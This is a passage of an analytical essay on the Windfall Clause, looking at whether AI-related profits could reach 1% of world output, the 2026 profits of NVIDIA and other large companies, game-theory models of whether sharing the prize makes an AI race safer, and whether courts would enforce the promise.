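O'Keefe and colleagues think AI could be a natural global oligopoly, an industry that tends towards one or a few dominant companies unless somebody intervenes. Training a leading model is a large one-off cost, and serving each extra customer costs comparatively little. A developer that spends $10 billion on training needs $100 from each of 100 million customers to recover it, but only $10 from each of a billion. The biggest developer can therefore undercut the others and still make money. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, and the small number of companies with exceptional access to researchers, data and computing power.

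This explains why there might be few AI companies, but not why they would be very profitable. Two developers with equally good models can keep cutting prices until neither recovers its training costs. Scarce computing power protects a developer that owns its chips and data centers, but if a developer rents them, its supplier may charge more.

AI could differ from earlier software in the size of its market. Pay for work is roughly half of gross world product (GWP), so if AI took over a fifth of that work, the work would be worth about 10% of GWP. A company that sold all of it at half the old cost would have revenue of 5% of GWP, and if it kept a fifth of that as profit, it would reach the 1% threshold. The doubtful assumption is that one company sells all of it. That might happen if a developer's own models did most of its research and its lead kept growing. In that case, today's competition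 would be a poor guide to the future market.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim to know whether the gains from AI will appear as one company's profits. They say economists are far from agreeing on how concentrated the AI industry will become, and that privacy rules could limit the advantage a company gets from holding a lot of data.

### What innovators have kept in the past

The best-known evidence on the other side is about innovation in general. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (William Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that companies kept about 2.2% of the value of the new technology they introduced, as profits above the ordinary return on investment. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. The estimate covers American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001.

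The figure is so low partly because innovators captured only about 7% of the value at first, and partly because imitation then reduced that share by about a fifth each year. At those rates, an innovation that continues to be worth $100 a year to society earns its inventor $7 a year at first, a little over $2 after five years, and less than $1 after ten.

This makes an AI windfall look very hard to earn. If innovators keep about 2% of the value, profits of 1% of GWP require AI to create half of everything the world produces. AI would have to double the world economy, and one company would have to collect the innovators' entire share. Even if AI accounted for all of world output and one company took the whole 2.2%, that company would owe about 0.25% of GWP under the Clause's illustrative brackets, which is a lot of money but a small part of the gain.

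There are good reasons not to apply the estimate so mechanically. It is an average, and a few companies can keep far more. The Clause is meant for those exceptions. Timing also matters, because the Clause applies to each year's profits separately. At the initial 7%, AI would need to account for only about 14% of world output to give one company a windfall, if that company had no rivals.

The Clause also counts ordinary returns, which Nordhaus left out. A company that had invested $10 trillion in data centers and earned a normal 10% on them would report $1 trillion a year in profit, most of the way to the threshold, without any special profit from innovation. AI needs so much equipment that this could matter a good deal. The Clause could also treat a return that investors regard as fair as a windfall.

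Nordhaus's estimate is decent evidence against expecting a windfall, then, but weak evidence that one can't happen.

### Where the largest companies stand

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) projected world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. At that level, a signatory would start to owe money once its annual profits passed $126.3 billion, and its profits would count as a windfall at $1.263 trillion.

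In 2018, Saudi Aramco was the only company O'Keefe and colleagues found above the lower line. Several American technology companies have since crossed it. The chipmaker NVIDIA reported net income of $65.3 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026. Four such quarters would total $261 billion, or 0.21% of GWP.

Net income is profit after tax, however, and the Clause counts profit before income tax. Operating income, which is calculated before tax, interest and gains on investments, is a closer match. NVIDIA's was $77.5 billion for the quarter, or $310 billion a year at that rate. NVIDIA expects to pay 16% to 18% of its profits in tax, and adding tax at those rates back to its net income gives a similar annual figure of $311 billion to $319 billion.

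| Company | Period | Operating income, yearly | Share of GWP | Owed under the Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Quarter to October 2026, times four | $310 billion | 0.25% | $1.8 billion |
| Alphabet | Quarter to September 2026, times four | $162 billion | 0.13% | $360 million |
| Apple | Year to September 2025 | $133 billion | 0.11% | $150 million |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | $129 billion | 0.11% | $100 million |

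For Apple and Microsoft, the table uses fiscal 2025 results and the IMF's figure for world output that year, $118.2 trillion. Multiplying one quarter's results by four gives only a rough annual figure, especially for a company growing as fast as NVIDIA. Over its last four completed quarters, NVIDIA had operating income of about $240 billion and would have owed about $1.1 billion.

The four companies together would owe around $2.4 billion a year, roughly 30 cents for each person alive. NVIDIA paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks in a single quarter. Even if the four merged, they would earn less than 0.6% of gross world product.

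NVIDIA's profit as a share of GWP is also less unusual than Aramco's after-tax profit suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues used the after-tax figure of $111 billion for 2018, but Saudi Arabia taxes the company at about 50%. Before tax, Aramco made around 0.25% of GWP that year, the same share as NVIDIA makes now.

The speed of NVIDIA's growth is more surprising. Its operating income was $86.8 billion in the year to January 2025, about 0.08% of GWP, and $137.3 billion the following year, about 0.12%. (Both figures exclude the cost of paying staff in shares.) In the latest quarter, operating income was 115% higher than a year earlier. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $1.4 trillion a year, just above the windfall threshold, based on the IMF's forecasts of world output.

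O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unlikely that any company would go quickly from owing nothing to earning a windfall. On this path, NVIDIA would make small payments for only about three years in between.

NVIDIA probably won't stay on this path. To make a profit of 1% of gross world product (GWP) at its current margins, it would need customers to spend more than $2 trillion a year, which they would eventually have to earn back. Its forecasts for the last two quarters also assumed no sales of data-center computing products in China, which has about a sixth of the world economy. Without those sales, it would have to reach 1% of GWP from the other five-sixths.

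### What counts as profit

Whether Alphabet's profits rose depends on how profit is defined. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), its operating income rose by 30% to $40.58 billion in the third quarter, but its net income fell by 24%, mainly because of an $8.66 billion loss on shares it owns in other companies.

Income before tax would normally include such losses. Subtracting this one leaves about $128 billion a year, just above the threshold for paying, and cuts Alphabet's payment from $360 million to about $14 million. A year earlier, Alphabet had a gain of $10.73 billion on its shareholdings. If it had earned that quarter's income all year, it would have owed around $500 million, although its operating business was earning less then. A contract could avoid these swings by using operating income, but then a company that made its money from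 shares in other AI companies would owe nothing on those gains.

The contract would also need to define world output. The IMF also publishes a total adjusted for price differences between countries, which is $222.8 trillion for 2026. If the contract used that figure, NVIDIA would owe about $870 million instead of $1.8 billion, and the other three companies in the table would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting a body such as the World Bank supply the figure. That would prevent most disputes if the contract specified which of that body's figures to use.

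The illustrative brackets also apply to a company's whole profit, not just the part that comes from AI, so Apple would pay largely because it sells phones. This keeps the calculation simple and avoids arguments about how much of Google's advertising income comes from AI, but it makes the payments a poor measure of who is gaining from AI. Google Cloud, where Alphabet sells AI computing and services to businesses, earned $11.12 billion in the quarter, a little over a quarter of Alphabet's operating income.

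### The developers are still losing money

OpenAI, by contrast, had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A company with a loss owes nothing under the Clause. OpenAI would owe nothing even if it had no costs, because its revenue, which The Wall Street Journal put at about $50 billion a year in late November, is only 0.04% of GWP.

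A developer may have the power to charge high prices and still report a loss, because it is spending more than it earns on the next model. But if it has to spend that much every year to keep its customers, it will never make a profit. The most important thing to know about an AI developer may be whether its training costs are an investment or a permanent cost of staying in business, and a single year's accounts can't show which.

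Meanwhile, the companies that sell computing power are doing very well. NVIDIA's revenue doubled in a year, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 73.4% to 74.8%. If rivals were forcing NVIDIA to cut its prices, the margin ought to have fallen. Google Cloud kept about 36 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating income, up from about 24 cents.

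The AI industry is already quite concentrated, but the profits have gone mainly to the suppliers. A Windfall Clause for companies that train AI models would have missed nearly all of those profits. Yelizarova's warning that nobody knows which kind of company will end up with the money looks right so far.

### Falling prices and free models

Falling prices help explain why developers struggle to hold on to their gains. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

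Developers also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that in early December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. A developer that charges a high price for a new ability therefore has only a few months before its customers can get something similar from any company with enough chips.

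This is a serious problem for the view that the gains will go to one big winner, at least as a description of 2026. It fits Nordhaus's account of how imitation reduces an innovator's profits, except that in his account they shrink by a fifth a year.

Still, a developer can make large profits even when AI is cheap. Its costs may fall as fast as its prices. If the price of a task falls 13-fold and people buy 20 times as much, revenue rises by about half. Many customers also want the best model available and will pay extra for a three-month lead, particularly if the newer model can finish a job that the older one can't. Open-weight models stay close to the best models only while companies are willing to pay to train them and then give them away. If those companies stopped, the gap could widen within a year.

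Free models do little to reduce hardware suppliers' profits, because they also need chips to run. A hospital in Nairobi that switches from a closed model to an open one stops paying the developer, but it still has to buy or rent the hardware.

If competition does pass most of the gains to users, the Clause will pay out nothing. That wouldn't necessarily be a failure, since users like the hospital would get their share directly, but it would be one for people like the bookkeeper in Dhaka, who lose their wages to cheap AI.

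### Which companies would have to sign

A clause covering AI profits in 2026 would need to include chipmakers and cloud companies as well as the developers of AI models. It might later need to include any banks, retailers or drug companies that replace most of their staff with AI and keep the savings. Nobody can list these companies in advance, which strengthens the case for a tax.

Lower thresholds would raise more money from the companies that do sign. If each threshold were a tenth as high, NVIDIA would owe about $38 billion a year at its current pace (12% of its operating income) instead of $1.8 billion. But NVIDIA already knows it would owe that much, so it has little reason to sign.

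Several figures would give early warning of a windfall. The most direct is the most profitable AI company's pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (GWP). If that company is NVIDIA, the share has roughly tripled in two years. If the share reached 0.5%, there would be good reason to take the 1% threshold seriously, because at NVIDIA's recent rate of growth it would get from 0.5% to 1% in about a year.

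The most useful measure for the developers is how much revenue they have left after paying for computing power and the training of new models. If that became strongly positive at one company while its rivals kept losing money, the case for a single winner would be much stronger than it is today. It would be stronger still if open-weight models fell two or three years behind and the price of a given ability stopped dropping. Stock market listings by OpenAI and Anthropic would make their finances easier to follow, since listed companies have to publish their accounts every quarter.

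## Whether companies would sign, and what signing would do to the race

The Clause pays out only if the company that earns a windfall has signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues think a company could benefit overall from signing, because the benefits would start immediately and the payments might never come due.

### What a company would gain

A company might sign to win over its customers. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies in which companies that spend more on good causes also do better financially. That is weak evidence that giving raises profits, because profitable companies have more to give away. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite a sceptic, David Vogel, who thinks giving pays only for companies that build their brand on it or that activists have targeted. A famous AI developer could fit both descriptions, but a chipmaker that sells mainly to other companies has less to gain.

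Signing might also help with recruiting. The report cites *Is Corporate Social Responsibility Associated with Lower Wages?* (Nyborg and Zhang, 2013), which compared Norwegian wage records with data on firms' reputations and found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. According to IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, the data covered more than 100,000 full-time employees, but the effect appeared almost entirely among men. This may be because the job categories were too broad, which would also be a reason to doubt the 38% figure.

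*Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* has better evidence, from a field experiment with more than 1,100 job seekers. Advertising the work as socially oriented attracted 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% pay rise would have, and the workers it attracted were more productive. This makes the recruiting motive believable, though people are probably drawn more to doing useful work every day than to working for a company that may give away money in 2060.

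The last motive is political. If a company earned 1% of gross world product while many people were losing their jobs, governments might tax it heavily or seize it. O'Keefe and colleagues think governments would be less likely to do this if the company had signed, because the people expecting its payments would object. A foreign government that seized the company's local business would also anger every other country waiting for a share.

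This is more convincing abroad than at home, where voters may resent a company that sends most of its windfall overseas. Signing wouldn't rule out a heavy tax either. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post by Larks, points out that the tax and the Clause payment could together exceed the company's whole profit. If the tax were 60%, with no deduction for the Clause payment, a company paying the Clause's top rate of 50% would owe $1.10 on each extra dollar it earned.

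### What the promise costs

O'Keefe and colleagues describe signing as a costly signal of good intentions, but they also argue that it costs very little. These claims can't both be entirely right, since a promise that costs a company almost nothing is weak evidence of its good intentions.

The estimated cost of about $650 million, for a company signing in 2019, assumes a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 (in 2010 dollars). That date is close to 2061, AI experts' median forecast at the time for when AI would outperform people at every economically relevant task. The estimate discounts future payments by 10% a year, roughly the return investors expect from internet software companies.

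At a 10% return, $100 today becomes $110 next year, so a debt of $110 due next year costs $100 today. The standard method therefore divides by 1.1 for each year of waiting. The report multiplies by 0.9 instead, which turns $110 into $99. The difference is small over one year but not over 41:

- The report's method: 1% × $488.12 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + …) = 1% × $64.9 billion = $649 million.
- The standard method: 1% × $488.12 billion × (1/1.1⁴¹ + 1/1.1⁴² + …) = 1% × $108 billion = $1.08 billion.

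The corrected cost, $1.08 billion, is about two-thirds higher, but it doesn't undermine the report's conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their figure with the $414 million, in 2010 dollars, that the drug company Gilead Sciences gave away in 2015, more than any other company. The corrected cost is 2.6 times what Gilead gave in that one year, but it covers the promise forever and is equivalent to about $108 million a year. A company that spent $2 billion a year on staff could recover that annual amount by paying them a little over 5% less.

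O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise could do much good even though it costs so little, because shareholders should discount distant payments steeply but the public shouldn't discount many of the benefits at the same rate. Extreme inequality in 2060 will be just as bad for the people living with it as it would be today. They also think the Clause could reassure people even if no company ever earned a windfall.

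The 1% chance and the 2060 date matter far more than the discounting error. The table keeps the annual payment at $488.12 billion and uses the standard method. Every row after the first is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Chance of a windfall | First payment | Expected cost of signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | In 41 years (signed in 2019) | $1.08 billion |
| 1% | In 34 years (signed in 2026) | $2.10 billion |
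| 1% | In 10 years | $20.7 billion |
| 10% | In 10 years | $207 billion |

Signing the Windfall Clause is cheap only if a company does it early. Even if the company's prospects never change, the cost rises by 10% a year as 2060 approaches, and it has almost doubled since 2019. If the company also finds that it is ahead of its rivals, the cost can rise a hundredfold.

It may already be too late to get NVIDIA to sign. At its current pace, it would owe $1.8 billion a year. If those payments continued forever without growing, their present value would be about $18 billion, before allowing for any chance of a windfall. OpenAI is losing money, so it could sign without facing an immediate bill. But a developer that raises money by telling investors it will transform the economy can't easily tell them that its chance of a windfall is only 1%.

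### How sharing the prize could make a race safer

Signing could also benefit a company by making its rivals more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a Windfall Clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race.

In the model, several companies compete to develop transformative AI first. Each has a fixed capability, which is how fast it could develop the AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

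A company that wins without a disaster gets 1. If a rival wins without a disaster, the company gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much the company minds losing. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, the company doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, one is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. The leader would like to be perfectly safe, but safety slows it down and makes it easier to overtake. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2. Winning is then worth about *s* − 0.2 to the runner-up, while losing is worth 0.5*s*, so it will accept second place only if *s* is 0.4 or less. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

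Under the Clause, the winner gives away a share *g* of the prize. The companies may like the causes that receive the money, so each unit given away is still worth 1 − *d* to them, where *d* measures how much they mind the donation. The values become:

- Winning without a disaster: (1 − *g*) + *g*(1 − *d*).
- A rival winning without a disaster: (1 − *g*)(1 − *e*) + *g*(1 − *d*).

If the winner gives away two-thirds of the prize and *d* is 0.25, winning is worth 0.83 instead of 1, and losing is worth 0.67 instead of 0.5. The runner-up then has so little to gain from overtaking that the leader can choose full safety. Both companies are better off promising to give most of the prize away, because once the risk of disaster is included, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.83 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.67.

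Companies might instead sign before they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues consider two companies whose capabilities can be anywhere between 0 and 2, with *e* at 0.5. The companies learn each other's capabilities only after deciding whether to sign. Without a Clause, the average chance of disaster is about 23%, and each company's expected payoff is about 0.58. If the winner has to give away the entire prize, both companies get 1 − *d* whoever wins, so neither has any reason to rush. Signing then raises each company's expected payoff if *d* is below about 0.42.

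The Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks giving away its winnings while a rival keeps everything. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, whether because there are more competitors, they are more closely matched, or they care more about losing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with a different model, in which two companies can't sustain a joint slowdown if the danger is low.

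Bova and colleagues also find that companies often have more reason to sign once they know each other's capabilities. They conclude that companies that signed early would rarely want to leave, but their main example gives reason to doubt this. A leader that is ahead by at least *e* can win with full safety anyway, so the Clause only costs it money. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, one company is ahead by at least 0.5 in about 56% of races. The leader would prefer to have no Clause in all of those races, so the promise is reliable only if the leader can't get out of it.

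In the model, only one company can win, a disaster hurts every company equally, and no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. In reality, several companies may succeed at once, and they can also lobby, merge or copy each other's work.

### Why it matters who gets the money

The most questionable assumption is that companies value the donations. A chief executive who cares about malaria might, but a shareholder who wants only profit gets nothing from them. The table uses the earlier race, in which the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the winner gives away two-thirds of the prize. The last row extends the published model by assuming that the winner values the donation in full and the loser values it at a quarter.

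| Who receives the money | Value of winning | Value of losing | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no Clause) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Causes both companies like | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Causes neither company values | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| The winner's favourite causes | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |

If the companies don't value the donations at all, the Clause reduces the value of winning and losing by the same proportion, so safety doesn't change. The companies also wouldn't sign, because the Clause would make them poorer. If the winner can spend the money on its own favourite causes, the race becomes more dangerous than without the Clause.

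Larks worries that the Clause could intensify the race. Without a Clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company has 10% of the profits to spend. If the Clause takes half the profits and the chief executive decides where that half goes, they have 5% to spend on themselves and another 50% to spend on causes, including political ones. Many people would prefer the second arrangement. The chief executive's rivals would have even more reason to fear losing, especially if they disliked the winner's politics.

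A commenter on the post replied that O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed paying an independent body. Larks answered that no company was known to have set one up, and that management would probably have a lot of influence over its makeup. Larks's objection is strong against a vague promise to benefit humanity, but weak against a trust that must pay everyone equally. The post suggests that all the companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, and lists equal cash payments to everyone as one option.

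For companies that care only about money, paying the runner-up would do more to slow the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals that must each decide when to deploy a dangerous AI system. A disaster hurts both equally, whichever causes it, so its size doesn't affect whether a company would rather go first or second. A company would rather go first once the prize is worth more than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), where *I* is the cost of deploying, π is the chance that deployment goes well and *S* is the runner-up's share.

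Suppose deployment costs $100 billion and has a 50% chance of going well, and a disaster would cost each of two companies $1 trillion. Without sharing, the companies rush to deploy once the prize passes $200 billion. Someone who cared about both companies' losses would wait until it reached $2.2 trillion. The runner-up would have to receive about 45% of the prize for the companies to wait that long.

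Tan presents the Windfall Clause as a way to do this, but the Clause pays outsiders rather than the losing company. In the same example, the winner would have to give outsiders about 91% of the prize to get the same effect. A dollar paid to the runner-up has twice the effect of a dollar paid to outsiders, because it makes losing more attractive as well as making winning less attractive. Under the illustrative brackets, even a company earning 10% of GWP would give away only about 18% of its profits, so the Clause would do little to slow this race. But paying rivals would leave less for everyone else, and Larks thinks that paying the investors in all the competing companies would probably violate antitrust law.

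### If some companies don't sign

Investors may prefer a company that hasn't promised away part of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues take this concern seriously because such a preference would handicap the companies most willing to share. They argue, however, that windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up little of a company's present value. But they cite evidence that a few enormous successes produce much of the return on venture capital, and people who invest in AI developers may be paying mainly for the small chance of such a success.

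The handicap under the illustrative brackets would still be modest. If half of a developer's value came from the chance of earning 2% of GWP, the Clause would take about a tenth of that half and lower the developer's value by around 5%. The developer would then have to sell about 5% more shares to raise the same money. That would matter in an expensive race, but probably wouldn't decide it. Exempting new investors would remove this handicap, but could leave very little for the distributor.

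Partial signing also does less to slow the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if a common rule sets their pace. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe in the race, a figure taken from another group's scenario, and the chance under the common rule is 6%. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the danger falls much less than if the rule bound all three.

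Gan attributes most of the racing to competition for a commercial prize. If arriving early did half as much to improve a lab's odds of winning, the labs would take about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. By the same formula, the effect would be the same if all three labs signed a Clause that gave outsiders two-thirds of the extra prize that only the winner gets. The illustrative brackets never take more than half of a company's profits.

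If a Windfall Clause took effect only once every competitor had signed, investors could not move their money to a rival that wasn't bound by it. But any one company could then block the Clause by refusing to sign. American companies can agree on a common text, as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia did in September 2026 when they signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. But that accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. A Windfall Clause would require much more of companies, and Chinese developers would have to sign it too.

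### Would only the likely losers sign?

The less likely a company is to earn a windfall, the less it has to lose by promising to share one. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and use it to answer critics who fear that signing would look like boasting about the company's future size. They argue that because directors have a duty to shareholders, a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it doesn't expect a windfall soon.

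If signing suggests weak prospects, a developer looking for investors has a reason not to sign, even if the promise would cost it very little. This would matter less if all the leading companies signed on the same day, because investors could not then use signing to judge any one of them.

Selection is therefore a serious objection to a Clause that companies join one at a time. The objection gets stronger once one company has a clear lead, because its rivals would be glad to sign and the leader would not.

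## Whether a court would enforce the promise

If a signatory earned a windfall, somebody would probably try to stop the payments. Shareholders could sue the directors for giving away the company's money, or the company could refuse to pay and leave the distributor to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues think the promise would survive a shareholder challenge under Delaware law, and Chinese company law openly encourages some corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues say much less about what the distributor could recover if the company refused to pay.

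### May directors give the money away?

Delaware companies may give to charity, but their directors must use that power in the company's interest. Courts rarely second-guess directors about what that interest is. Under the business judgment rule, a judge doesn't assess whether a decision was wise if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and honestly believed it would help the company, even through a benefit as vague as goodwill.

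Gifts must also be reasonable. Delaware judges use the federal limit on tax deductions for gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide but not a strict rule. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one Delaware case on the point, Sullivan v. Hammer. One side valued a company's gift to a museum at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found few modern challenges to corporate giving, and no American court had struck down a gift in any of them.

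A payment under the Clause could be well over 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it, not by what the company ends up owing. If courts judged directors by results, directors would avoid risks that are good for shareholders on average.

Supporters of the Clause compare it with stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy its shares later at a fixed price. Earlier that year, the company had been valued at $100 million. When Zuckerberg used the options in 2012 and 2013, they brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but in 2005 nobody knew how well Facebook would do, so the options were worth far less then.

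This is a good argument for valuing a promise on the day a company makes it, but it doesn't show that the Clause would count as reasonable. Facebook got Zuckerberg's work in return, and the options gave him a reason to raise the share price. A signatory gets mainly goodwill, which is much harder to value.

O'Keefe and colleagues admit that judges might depart from precedent with such an unusual contract. They also note that the law might allow directors to sign the Clause but not to carry it out, because each payment would be unreasonably large by the time it fell due. They expect courts to reject this reading, since directors often make deals that look sensible at the time and turn out badly.

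### Why the promise would bind

American courts generally enforce bargains but not promises of gifts. If a man promises his niece a car and then changes his mind, she usually can't sue him for it. The simplest way around this is to make the Clause a bargain, in which the distributor promises something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's part in them.

Even without a bargain, a court can enforce a promise that somebody has relied on, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, doesn't require charities to prove that they relied on a pledge. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments during a fundraising campaign and dies after paying two, and the donor's estate has to pay the rest. California and New York still require evidence that someone acted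 on the promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor or persuading another company to sign would be enough.

A bargain is still safer, because under promissory estoppel a court may limit the award to what justice requires. If a small foundation had hired twenty people because of the promise, a judge might award it only enough to cover its losses rather than $488 billion a year.

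### Could shareholders block the payments?

Shareholders could ask for an injunction, a court order forbidding the company to pay. They would have to show that the law was on their side, that money couldn't repair the harm and that the order would be fair to everyone affected. Delaware courts seem to treat any threatened breach of directors' duties as harm that money can't repair, so O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on fairness to argue against an injunction. The distributor would have a contract and would have done nothing wrong, and courts rarely cancel contract rights in that situation.

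In 2012, for example, shareholders of the energy company El Paso challenged its merger with Kinder Morgan. The judge thought they would probably win, but refused to rewrite the deal because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the terms they wanted. In the Revlon case, by contrast, a Delaware court blocked benefits that Revlon had promised a friendly bidder, which had helped Revlon shut out a rival bid. A distributor that had helped directors rush the Clause through just before a windfall might look more like Revlon's friendly bidder than like Kinder Morgan.

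Shareholders also have limited time to sue. Delaware courts normally allow about three years for a claim that directors broke their duty, starting on the day of the wrong even if the shareholders didn't know about it. In Kahn v. Seaboard, the plaintiffs sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, arguing that the company kept committing new wrongs as long as it performed the contract. The court disagreed because the company was legally obligated to make the payments. If a company signed the Clause in 2027, a shareholder who first objected in 2060 would therefore almost certainly be too late.

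### Does the argument still work in 2026?

The argument for enforcing the promise is strongest when a windfall is a remote possibility. O'Keefe and colleagues write that signing wouldn't breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent". For the leading companies, the expected cost of signing may no longer be small. If there is a 1% chance of a windfall starting in ten years, the expected cost is roughly $31 billion in today's dollars, about 10% of NVIDIA's yearly operating income at its current pace. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is about a full year's operating income. A court might find the cost much more reasonable if it compared it with many years of income instead of one, but no case settles whether it should.

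The tax guideline is even less help to a developer that is losing money, because 10% of taxable income is zero for a company that has none. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). The company's market value would be a better measure. In the earlier example, where half of a developer's value came from hopes of a windfall, the Clause took only about 5% of the developer's total value. If a windfall became more likely, the expected cost would rise, but so would the value of the company. Directors who used this comparison could still make a reasonable case for signing.

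The three-year limit on suing protects a signatory less than it once did. In the 2020 report's example, the windfall was 41 years away. If NVIDIA kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach the windfall threshold in about two years, so its shareholders could still sue after the money arrived. Judges are supposed to ignore hindsight, but that would be hard then.

OpenAI and Anthropic have another defence because both are public benefit corporations (OpenAI since its recent restructuring). Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware's statute protects a decision about that balance if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, although in a listed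 company $2 million worth is enough, which is a very small stake in a company of this size.

This probably restores much of the defence for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't help NVIDIA or Alphabet, which are ordinary for-profit companies. It also lets directors share profits but doesn't require them to, so the distributor would still need a contract. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", but a farmer in Malawi can't sue the company for failing to benefit her. Lévesque, a law professor who compared the structures of the leading AI companies, finds that they all end up putting financial interests first.

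### What a distributor could recover

A court might find that a company had broken its contract and still award the distributor very little. John Bridge, then a law student, explained why in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. The post was part of a series on the Effective Altruism Forum that Bridge shelved in 2023.

The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. If the company has already earned a windfall, it owes a sum that the distributor can calculate, and Bridge sees no special difficulty in recovering it. Recovery is harder if the company breaks the contract earlier, perhaps by selling its technology to a company that hasn't signed, because the distributor has lost only a chance of future money. Bridge writes about English courts, which value such a chance according to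 its likelihood but ignore it if it is "remote speculation". To be recoverable, the loss must also have seemed "not unlikely" when the parties signed.

Suppose the technology would bring the distributor $500 billion if it succeeded. The company privately puts the chance of success at 80%, but a sceptical judge puts it at 2%. Keeping the promise would cost the company $400 billion on average, while breaking it would cost $10 billion in damages, or nothing if the judge dismissed the idea as speculation. Economists call it an efficient breach when a party breaks a contract because that costs less than keeping it.

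The distributor's case for damages also conflicts with the directors' defence. The directors would justify signing by arguing that a windfall was very unlikely, and the distributor would have to dispute that to win damages. Bridge suggests a term in which both sides agree that a windfall is a realistic prospect, but thinks an English court would probably strike it out as a penalty. In Delaware, the same term would help any shareholder suing the directors for promising too much.

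The parties could instead let a panel of experts estimate the chance of a windfall. But the company would want sceptics on the panel, and it would know more about its own technology than the experts did.

The distributor would be better off if a court ordered the company to keep its promise, a remedy called specific performance. Courts usually refuse this for a promise of money, because they consider damages adequate. English courts also refuse it if the promise was purely a gift, or if the order would make the company break a contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith. They are more willing to order the delivery of something the claimant can't buy elsewhere, so a promise of a special class of shares would be easier to enforce than a promise of cash. Asking for specific performance could help even if the court refused it, because the court might then calculate damages at a later date,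 when the windfall had arrived.

Proving the breach would be difficult too. To undo a sale, the distributor would need to show what the technology was worth at the time of the sale, that it was valuable enough to trigger the Clause, that the company knew or should have known this, and that the buyer acted in bad faith. Regular reports to the distributor would make this easier, but Bridge doubts that a company would accept such close monitoring.

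Bridge's analysis covers English law and comes with a warning that it may contain mistakes, but American courts have a similar rule and generally refuse damages that a claimant can't prove with reasonable certainty. Proving damages would be a serious problem if a company escaped the Clause before earning a windfall, and much less of one if it earned the windfall openly. Publicity would also help, because a buyer could hardly claim not to know about the Clause if everyone in the industry knew that the company had signed it. A company that broke a well-known promise might also lose staff and customers, or face the heavy taxes it had hoped to avoid by signing.

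### A company too powerful to sue

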